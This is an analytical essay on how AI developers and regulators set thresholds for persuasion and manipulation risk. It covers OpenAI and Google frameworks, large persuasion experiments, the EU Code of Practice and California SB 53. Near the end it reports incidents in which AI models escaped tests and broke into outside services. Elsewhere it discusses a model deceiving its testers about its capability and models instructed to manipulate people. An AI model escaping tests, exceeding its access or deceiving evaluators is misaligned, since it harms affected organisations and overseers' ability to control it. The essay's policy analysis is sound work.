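OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated a model's persuasiveness by comparing it with that of human persuaders. At Low, a model was about as persuasive as a low-quality article. At Medium, it matched ordinary human work, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. At High, it was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and at Critical, it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, and OpenAI's main concern was that a model could produce anything up to its own level for almost nothing.

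OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was Medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that risk was High or lower. In August 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o Medium for persuasion, which allowed its release. The Medium rating was due to the model's written arguments, while its voice rated Low.

Researchers can test whether a model reaches OpenAI's Medium level by showing some people a newspaper column and others the model's version of it, then asking both groups what they think. The High level compares the model with a country-wide change agent, and researchers cannot recruit a sample of such people. OpenAI therefore had no obvious way to measure the boundary between Medium and High, which was the only one that could have stopped a release. The company acknowledged that its levels were speculative.

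### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

In April 2025 OpenAI explained the removal by saying that it believed many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria for inclusion. It did not specify which of the five criteria they failed. OpenAI did not make persuasion a Research Category either. It said it would rely on its published rules for model behaviour, which prohibit manipulating political views, on a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigations of misuse. It also supported technical standards and state laws for showing where content came from.

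The blogger thezvi concluded in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the only technical ground for excluding persuasion was the rule that harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. He objected that persuasion "could easily be something you couldn't undo or stop", because the people who would have to stop it would have been persuaded not to. A model at the old Critical level could also convince its testers that it was not at that level.

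This objection is strongest for a model that can persuade almost anyone, and no published experiment has found one. A weaker version applies to ordinary persuasion, because the consequences of a belief can outlast the belief itself. A voter who changes her mind a month after an election can't take back her vote, and a pensioner who realises that an investment was a bad idea may not recover the money. An assessor who asks only whether people's minds can be changed back will therefore underestimate how much of the harm is permanent.

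*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune, includes interviews with other critics who had different concerns. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at several policy institutes, said that persuasion might be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might give a risk lower priority just as their models approached it. Her concern is reasonable because GPT-4o was rated one level below High, the rating that would have required OpenAI to withhold the model, though there is no sign that OpenAI had a model close to that level.

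An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambivalent than help with weapons. That ambivalence makes a threshold hard to set. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, and a model that is good at this may be just as good at spreading them.

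### What Google's level leaves open

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced Google's manipulation level in September 2025. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", reasonably resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google kept this wording in version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, but labels the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set these for weapons and misaligned AI, but not for manipulation.

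The level contains no numbers, and its main terms, "systematically" and "substantially", can rank models differently. Suppose one model moves 60% of the people who talk to it by 5 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and another moves 5% of them by 60 points. The average shift is 3 points in both cases. The first model changes beliefs more systematically and the second more substantially, so an assessor would need to know whether a model must do both and how much of each is enough.

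"Systematically" could also mean that a model succeeds on many topics, in many countries, or whenever a user asks it to, and a model might pass one of these tests but fail another. A definition of "substantially" needs to specify when the shift is measured as well as how large it must be, because a shift that is large at the end of a conversation may be small a month later. The level mentions both beliefs and behaviour, so the definition also needs to specify whether a model reaches it by changing what people think about a charity but not what they give.

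"Identified high stakes contexts" implies that a list exists, but the level does not include one. Pension advice is high-stakes for the person who receives it, and an election is high-stakes for a country even if each voter has little to lose, so the two contexts call for different experiments. The final phrase, about harm at severe scale, is even harder to apply, because deaths and dollars are poor measures of the harm from a distorted election.

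Google recommends moderate security for the weights of a model at this level, equivalent to the second level of RAND's scale with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google argues that stricter security would harm innovation too much, given that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and society has workable defences against large-scale misuse. Google recommends the same security for its weapons and cyberattack levels, though for different reasons, and reserves stricter security for models that speed up or automate AI research.

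OpenAI had excluded persuasion on similar grounds, since a slow harm with social remedies would fail its fifth criterion. Google took much the same view of the danger but used it to choose a level of protection, which seems better. Slowness is a good reason to spend less on guarding a model's weights, but not to skip testing the model.

### Google DeepMind's study of 10,101 people

Google's researchers have since tried to measure manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, investment and health in Britain, the United States and India. They assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions:

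- The first group read six cards that together favoured one side of a question.
- The second talked to a model with a hidden goal of persuading them, which had instructions not to deceive them or invent facts.
- The third talked to a model with the same kind of goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

Participants recorded their view on a scale from 0 to 100, read the cards or exchanged at least five messages with the model, and then recorded it again. They also made choices that appeared to have real consequences. They could sign a petition, donate part of a bonus, stake a bonus of about a dollar on an investment strategy or give up money for a trial of a food supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

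The results are clearest for people who initially opposed the side the cards or model favoured. The table gives the share of these people who had switched sides by the end, calculated from the study's counts and odds ratios.

| Topic | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

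On policy and investment, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards, and the small difference between the versions could be due to chance. On health, only the version with manipulative instructions did better than the cards. Participants found the health conversations repetitive and unhelpful. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on medical topics may have made it less engaging, and that the health cards, written as reviews by other users, may have been unusually convincing.

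The study's largest effect was on people who already leaned towards one of the two investments. After talking to the manipulative model, 49% of them moved at least half of their remaining money into that investment, compared with 17% of those who read the cards. The share who did so was about 2.9 times as high with the model, but the paper reports the effect as an odds ratio of 4.76. The odds are the number who moved that much divided by the number who did not, and they were about 0.96 with the model and about 0.20 with the cards.

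People's behaviour changed less than their beliefs. Of those who talked to the manipulative model, 62% invested some of their bonus, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. The model also got more people to sign a policy petition. It had no detectable effect on donations to political causes or supplement purchases.

The researchers also counted manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, such as appeals to fear and attempts to blame an out-group. These appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it had instructions to use them and 8.8% when it did not, yet it changed about the same number of minds in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with smaller changes of belief. Against a threshold based on tactics, the model would therefore score more than three times as high with the instructions as without them, but against one based on results it would score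 about the same.

Tactics may still be worth counting because a developer can observe a model's replies before release, and Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as a harm in itself because it bypasses a person's ability to reason. But the count depends on another AI model that classifies the replies. This classifier agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set. On a small sample of hard cases, its agreement with experts was only slightly better than chance. A threshold of 10% of replies would be of little use if one competent judge could find manipulative tactics in 7% of a model's replies and another in 13%.

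A count of changed minds has a different weakness, because it includes people who changed their minds for good reasons. The study had no group that talked to a balanced, helpful model, so some of the effect may come from having a conversation instead of reading cards. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call this measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy.

The results also depended on where people lived. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain and America in 22 of 24 comparisons. Success with one topic did not predict success with another. If "systematically" in Google's level means across topics and countries, these findings are evidence that Gemini 3 Pro has not reached it. If the word means reliably within one topic, the investment results come closer to meeting the level.

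King (2026) says in Google's summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that this kind of evaluation is the foundation of the company's manipulation testing for its models, including Gemini 3 Pro. Google has released the materials so that others can repeat the studies, and it plans to cover audio, video, images and AI agents. Neither King nor Akbulut and colleagues name an odds ratio at which a model would reach the level. If a later model scored 6, compared with 4.76 for Gemini 3 Pro, an outsider would know that manipulation had become easier but not whether Google had to act.

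### What makes a model persuasive

The largest persuasion experiment of 2025 came from outside the AI companies, led by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute and at universities. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults for three experiments with 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the effect as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

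The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by 11.8 points. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. This supports the suspicion that part of the effect in Google's study came from replacing cards with a conversation.

Bigger models were more persuasive, but other factors mattered more. Training a model with ten times as much computing power would make it about 1.6 points more persuasive, whereas two versions of GPT-4o of similar size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best and raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

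An automated checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims across all the conversations as accurate. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to rely on information, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. But the false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers explicitly told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

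These results complicate a capability threshold in two ways. First, a developer that tests a model with an ordinary prompt will underestimate what a determined user can get from it. Second, Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by training another model to pick the most persuasive of at least twelve draft replies. This raised the small model's effect on opinion from about 6 points to 9. Anybody can download such a model, so a developer that secures its best model does not deprive a propagandist of much. This is a better argument for Google's moderate security than either of the two Google gives.

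*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included untrained people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters and professional canvassers. AI beat the untrained people by 8.2 points, the debaters by 4.6 and the canvassers by 5.9. When participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, those who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity.

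Under the wording of OpenAI's 2023 levels, these models are well beyond Medium, since they beat both randomly chosen people and trained ones. We can't yet establish whether they have reached High, because that level requires a comparison with a country-wide change agent, and a champion debater is not one. They are not at Critical, which requires convincing almost everyone to act against their own interests. Only 48% of the people who initially opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it, and few of the questions required anyone to act against their own interests. If OpenAI had kept its old framework, it would now have to decide whether to withhold its models using a comparison that nobody knows how to make.

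### From one conversation to a population

Because participants are randomly assigned, these experiments can show that a conversation changed opinions, at least among the people who took part. They can also compare models with each other and with humans, and test whether a safeguard works. In the 2026 experiments, for example, the AI lost its entire advantage over the best-prepared humans when its messages were limited to a debater's length and speed.

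The change may not last. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the humans' effect. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

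This is evidence against thezvi's fear of self-sustaining persuasion, at least for single conversations with the models of the time. It is weaker evidence that persuasion does no lasting harm, since participants who gave money to Save the Children did not get it back when the effect wore off. Neither set of experiments tested what happens to someone who talks to the same persuasive assistant every day.

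The experiments provide even less evidence about how many people would have such conversations. If a campaign got 1% of a country's adults to talk to a persuasive model once, and each person's opinion moved by 12.9 points, the average opinion among all adults would move by 0.13 points. Once the effect on each person had faded to 1.9 points, the average would differ from its starting point by about 0.02 points. If half of all adults talked to a popular assistant with the same slant, the average would move by about 6.5 points at first and still differ by almost 1 point months later.

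Reach made a fiftyfold difference in this example, while the AI in the 2026 experiments was less than three times as persuasive as an untrained person. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly say that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness for mass influence. They doubt that many people would hold a sustained political conversation, typically 14 minutes in their studies, without being paid.

The example also assumes that nobody argues for the other side. If two opposing campaigns use equally good models, their effects may largely cancel out, even though each model would score highly in a test. The experiments also measure agreement rather than votes, so they cannot establish whose votes would change. A shift of 0.1 points would be negligible in most elections but might matter in a very close one.

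Expected harm is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. Trials of novices attempting a laboratory task and persuasion experiments both measure P but not N. A developer can reasonably act on P alone for biological weapons, because a single success could kill thousands of people. But a single success at persuasion, such as changing one person's mind about rail fares, usually does almost no harm. The harm becomes severe only when N is enormous, and N depends on how many people use the model and who controls what it argues for.

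Control over models could matter even if everybody had access to the same ones. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could tilt public debate by deciding which positions its models will argue for. Testing a model's persuasiveness would not detect this, because the danger would come from the developer's choices.

### Three tiers for the other risks

OpenAI returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, after the EU's Code of Practice made harmful manipulation a compulsory topic. The framework lists four risk areas and defines capability tiers for three of them.

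| Risk area | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Help comparable to public resources, or some technical help with known methods | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Little more than a search engine offers, or minor help to experts | Helps novices create known biological or chemical threats | Helps experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process for a biological one |
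| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level and deceives only when heavily prompted | Matches an expert on long tasks and reliably evades detection | Outperforms the best experts, and monitoring cannot rule out evasion |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None | None |

OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy. For the other three areas, the company estimates how severe and probable the harm is. For manipulation, it says its approach is still at an early stage, and that monitoring after release may be a better response than testing beforehand.

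The newness of the subject, which OpenAI cites as part of its reason, can't fully explain the missing tiers, because a company can publish provisional tiers while the science is immature. OpenAI did this for loss of control, where it describes its tiers as exploratory except those concerning AI self-improvement. It also wrote four levels for persuasion in 2023, when there was much less research to draw on.

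The argument for monitoring is stronger. If the harm depends mainly on how many people a campaign reaches, a company will learn more from watching how customers use its model than from testing the model on volunteers. OpenAI can look for a thousand accounts that post the same political message and close them, which it cannot do in a test before release because the accounts do not exist yet.

Monitoring has two gaps, however. OpenAI cannot see how people use other developers' models, including the small open models that Hackenburg and colleagues made more persuasive. It also has not published how much manipulation it would have to find before restricting a model as well as closing accounts. Without such a threshold, OpenAI could keep closing accounts without ever deciding whether to restrict the model.

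### Which conditions fail

OpenAI's 2023 framework did well on two of the four conditions for an actionable threshold, a specific action and an actor able to carry it out. A model rated High for persuasion could not go on sale until safeguards had reduced the risk, and OpenAI controlled its release. The framework failed on measurement at the High level, and its definition was too vague for two assessors to apply consistently.

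Google's level has the same pattern. If a model reaches it, Google must prepare a safety case and have a governance body approve it before external release. Google can do both, but it has defined the level only in words, and its experiments produce figures with nothing to compare them with. OpenAI's current approach does not meet the first condition, a definition in advance, because it has no tier for manipulation.

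Methods for measuring the effect on an individual are not especially immature. The persuasion experiments involved tens of thousands of people and produced fairly precise results, whereas Anthropic's laboratory trial in biology left the company unsure what its model could do. A developer could already use the existing methods to define "substantially" with a number, such as a 5-point advantage over professional canvassers that is still present after a month, in a trial with at least 2,000 participants. That threshold would be partly arbitrary, but so is a threshold of a ten-percentage-point rise in a biology trial.

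The experiments cannot show how that number relates to severe harm. More research would reduce some of the uncertainty, for instance about repeated conversations and about people who did not volunteer for a survey. But because the harm is broad, that research would not allow a developer to predict before release how many campaigns will use its model, what their opponents will do, or whether newspapers and election officials will notice.

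A developer can avoid the problem by setting a threshold for something narrower, and accuracy is a promising candidate. Participants in the 2026 experiments were largely unable to tell true claims from false ones, so Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy the models than on the audience. A company could promise to retrain a model before release if more than 15% of its claims are inaccurate when it is instructed to persuade. The company could measure this with a checker of the kind used in 2025 and do the retraining itself.

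This threshold would meet all four conditions but cover only part of the harm. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, so a model that passed could still change as many minds by selecting facts that favor one side, though it would mislead fewer people.

It is harder to find a useful action to take when a model crosses a threshold for persuasiveness itself. Several companies' models already outperform professional human persuaders, so a limit at that level would apply to most of the industry, and if one company withheld its model, its customers could switch to many others. Slowing a model down works in an experiment, but few people would use an assistant that took a minute and a half to write 50 words. Safeguards aimed at campaigns, such as checking the identity of customers who run thousands of conversations at once, would interfere less with ordinary use. They would also address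 the number of people reached, which a test of the model does not measure.

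## What the European Union, California and Britain chose to cover

The European Union's Code of Practice requires developers that follow it to set thresholds for manipulation as well as for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. These developers can no longer drop manipulation from their frameworks when they cannot find a workable threshold, as OpenAI did in April 2025. The EU's law is worded more broadly than the rules in California and Britain, which chose a narrower scope, but it has not yet led the largest developers to publish a usable threshold for any harm outside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

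### A wide definition with one narrow condition

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with systemic risk. To count as systemic under the Act, a risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to, for example, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer through the companies that build on a model to the people who use their products.

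The condition about impact is extremely broad, because fundamental rights include privacy and protection from discrimination, and almost any large-scale harm affects society as a whole. The condition about capabilities can exclude most of these harms. Suppose ten models of different ages screen job applications, and each rejects qualified women 5% more often than equally qualified men. A lawyer who looked at the impact would find a serious risk to a fundamental right, but under the condition about capabilities, the risk is not specific to the frontier if the newest model discriminates no more than the older ones.

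The Act leaves the details to the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to comply with their legal duties. The European Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, who consulted companies, civil society groups and other specialists over nine months. The drafters had to decide how much weight to give each condition.

### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in November 2024, required developers to assess six risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The second draft, a month later, kept discrimination compulsory. The third draft, in March 2025, required developers to assess only weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and moved discrimination to a list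 of optional risks.

A week later, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) explained that, after the move, developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) would have to define risk tiers, including an unacceptable tier, only for the compulsory risks. Outside assessors would only have to examine the risks that the developer had selected, so nobody would have to check whether a company should have included discrimination. Privacy was also on the optional list, and the draft did not mention environmental harm.

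The drafters argued that other laws were better suited to these risks, but the Center replied that each leaves a gap. The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights, but only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act requires public authorities that use high-risk systems to assess the effect on people's rights, but it requires this of only a minority of private firms. Data protection law applies to AI models case by case, depending on whether a model contains personal data.

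These gaps are real, but they don't show that a model developer can fill them. A developer cannot see which applicants a bank turns down, or why. It can, however, test whether its model rates the same application differently when the name changes. A small firm that builds on the model may have neither the staff nor the access to correct the problems it finds. The Center also pointed out that the draft required developers to share little information with such firms by default. Assigning the whole problem to these firms would therefore have left out the one company that could retrain the model.

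The Center also disputed the claim that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cited research on prejudice against African-American English, which found that larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. If that pattern held for frontier models, this kind of discrimination would meet even the narrow condition. The finding supports testing for the link, but research on one dialect does not show that discrimination in general gets worse as models improve.

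Later that month, about fifteen organisations and individual experts, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and Article 19, sent the Commission a joint letter, which the Center published as *Civil society's urgent warning*. They objected that the draft had also made it optional to assess whether a model could produce child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images. Supporters of the draft had argued that companies would find it easier to comply if the Code resembled their existing frameworks. The signatories replied that only one of the frameworks the drafters had cited made a meaningful attempt to address human rights or child abuse material, so a Code modelled on them would have the same gaps.

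The signatories also rejected the idea that these harms arise only in finished products. How a developer trains and adjusts a model affects what it will produce, and the Act gives developers duties throughout a model's life, even where other companies have duties too. Finally, the signatories cited a letter in which the legislators who had negotiated the Act said its definition did not need further narrowing.

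In a statement that accompanied the final Code in July 2025, the chairs described the link to frontier capabilities as the core of the Act's definition. They had written the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* for only 5 to 15 developers, but they expected hundreds of models to pass the Act's training threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, so they asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. The Future of Life Institute reproduces the statement with the text of the chapter.

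The chairs' reading of the law is probably better than the critics'. Hacker and colleagues reached much the same conclusion, although they would prefer a broader definition. But the critics are more persuasive about people's exposure to harm. A model that hundreds of companies build on can spread an old kind of discrimination much further than earlier models did, and a test of whether the capability is new will not detect the wider spread.

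### What the final Code requires

The final Code is wider than the third draft. It has the same four compulsory risks, which it calls specified systemic risks:

- **Weapons:** help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. This includes models that improve AI systems by themselves, which the first draft had listed separately.
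- **Cyber offence:** help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, which was closer to optional in March. They start by listing possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must draw on the Code's examples, which include discrimination, privacy, public mental health, economic security, the concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. The list again includes environmental harm.

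Each candidate risk then has to meet the Act's three conditions, including the one about frontier capabilities. A developer must therefore consider discrimination, but need not assess it further if it concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind. Unlike OpenAI's criteria, the Code does not exclude slow harms. Speed and irreversibility make a risk more likely to count as systemic, but neither is required. A gradual loss of jobs could qualify if a developer judged it specific to frontier capabilities.

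Measure 4.1 sets out what the developer must do about each risk it has identified. Normally, the developer must define measurable risk tiers in terms of what the model can do. It may add other measures to the definitions, such as how the model tends to behave or an estimate of the risk itself. At least one tier must be above anything the model has reached. If tiers do not suit a risk, the developer may use other criteria to decide whether that risk is acceptable, unless it is one of the four specified risks.

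| Kind of risk | What Measure 4.1 requires |
|---|---|
| One of the four specified risks | Measurable tiers, with at least one that the model has not reached |
| Another risk that the developer identifies as systemic | The same tiers, or other suitable criteria if tiers do not fit |
| A risk that the developer considers and rules out | Nothing |

The rule about an unreached tier prevents a developer from running out of thresholds. Suppose a company has three tiers for cyberattacks and its new model reaches the third. It must then write a fourth, which means deciding in advance what would worry it next. But the company could meet the rule with a tier so extreme that no model would reach it for a decade. The Code partly guards against this by requiring developers to justify their tiers and estimate when their models will exceed the highest one reached so far. A company that expected no model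 to reach its next tier before 2036 would have to say so in writing, and the Commission could ask why the gap was so large.

The Code requires the developer's framework to describe the safeguards required at each tier. The developer must also leave a safety margin in case tests are weak or safeguards fail. If it finds the overall risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead. It has to withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add protections and assess the risk again. The Code therefore requires all the parts of an actionable threshold for the four specified risks.

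The EU's Code of Practice leaves the thresholds to each company, which chooses the ability that marks a risk tier, the test that measures it and the risk it is willing to accept. Companies may describe the size of a risk with a word such as "moderate", which two companies could use for very different levels of danger. The chairs who drafted the Code had good reason to leave the numbers open, because tests go out of date quickly and there were no agreed figures to adopt. But this means a company can formally comply by defining a tier that outsiders could not apply.

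One of the Code's broader duties is more definite. Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and the deadline depends on the harm:

- Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or for breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

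The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly. If a court found that a recruitment firm's software had broken discrimination law, the model's developer would have fifteen days to report after learning that the model had contributed. This trigger covers much more than weapons and cyberattacks, and it meets the four conditions fairly well. But it requires only a report after someone has been harmed, and the developer may never hear about a rejected applicant who doesn't know that software made the decision.

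### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Asked about the escaped AI agents in September, a Commission spokesperson said it could also recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

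The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, had found the office very cooperative until then. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the questions covered how companies protect their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission also asked about copyright.

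Two incidents from the summer have since taken up much of the attention. In one, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the other, Anthropic's Claude gained access to three outside organisations during its own tests. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

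By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Officially, the Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not announced a fine, a restriction or a recall.

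The investigations may depend on when the law applies as well as which harms it covers. The Act exempts research, and the models were still in testing when they escaped. The Commission says developers' duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, one of the legal scholars Soares interviewed, described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market, and said there was no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then. If the exemption covers these tests, the EU could be unable to act on a harm that occurs before release, even with a complete list of risks.

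The reporting duty has already failed at least once. Soares writes that Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes shared software. Cyber incidents are the kind of harm that the largest developers have the most practice tracking. Reporting of discrimination, which is harder to notice, is unlikely to be more complete.

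None of the reported questions to developers is about discrimination or manipulation. One explanation is urgency, since a regulator should deal first with models that have broken into other companies' computers. Another is a lack of staff. The chairs had asked for 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit alone, but its evaluation unit had 36 just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If ten developers each submit tiers for four risks, those staff have 40 sets to examine, and with fifteen risks each they would have 150. A small regulator with a wide remit has to choose what to enforce, and its choice can narrow the law's scope in practice even if the text stays the same.

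Critics want the Commission to use more of its existing powers. Uuk reports an open letter to EU leaders in which several research and policy groups warn that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to develop the ability to verify those declarations, including test results.

### California's single-incident test

California took the opposite approach and wrote a narrow definition into the law itself. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

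- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This threshold is much lower than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the harm must come from a single incident. If a model contributed to ten separate thefts of $150 million each, none of them would qualify, even though the total would be $1.5 billion. The law also covers only a list of specific acts. A model that put a million people out of work or helped to swing an election would not pose a catastrophic risk under the law's definition, however much damage resulted.

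The oversight condition makes the law narrower than the companies' own frameworks in one respect. If a criminal gang used a model to find weaknesses in a power grid and directed each step of the attack, the model would be acting under human oversight, so the law's item on cyberattacks would not apply. OpenAI's framework and the EU's Code both cover that kind of help.

SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose information. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) present transparency and incident reports as ways to improve accountability and the evidence available to policymakers. The main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and review it every year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that they must also publish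 a report before releasing a new frontier model, including the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that this report must describe how third parties were involved.

Developers have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how a company is following its framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A company that promises to withhold a model above a certain threshold, releases it anyway and denies having done so could face a penalty of up to $1 million. The embarrassment might matter more than the fine to a company with billions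 of dollars in revenue.

California lets large developers set their own thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but they must describe them. The figure of 50 deaths is precise, but no test of a model produces a number of deaths, so the developer has to choose a capability that stands in for it. Earlier, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee adopted amendments to the bill that would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold and what they did in response. The final law requires, more generally, the results of assessments and the steps the developer took under its framework.

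A company can also change its thresholds if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have rewritten its threshold for AI research three times in 2026 without breaking this rule. The rule does make it harder to weaken a threshold quietly, which helps outsiders who compare successive versions.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition of these incidents is also narrow. Loss of control and theft of a model's weights count if they cause death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count if this shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. An agent that breaks into another company's database without hurting anybody may therefore fall outside the duty, although the EU's Code would require a report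 within five days if the breach was serious.

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues reviewed SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research organisation, about a year after California passed it. They call the law a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which governments risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. The law relies on companies to design their own risk management and gives public bodies some means of checking it. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out principles for the state's lawmakers.

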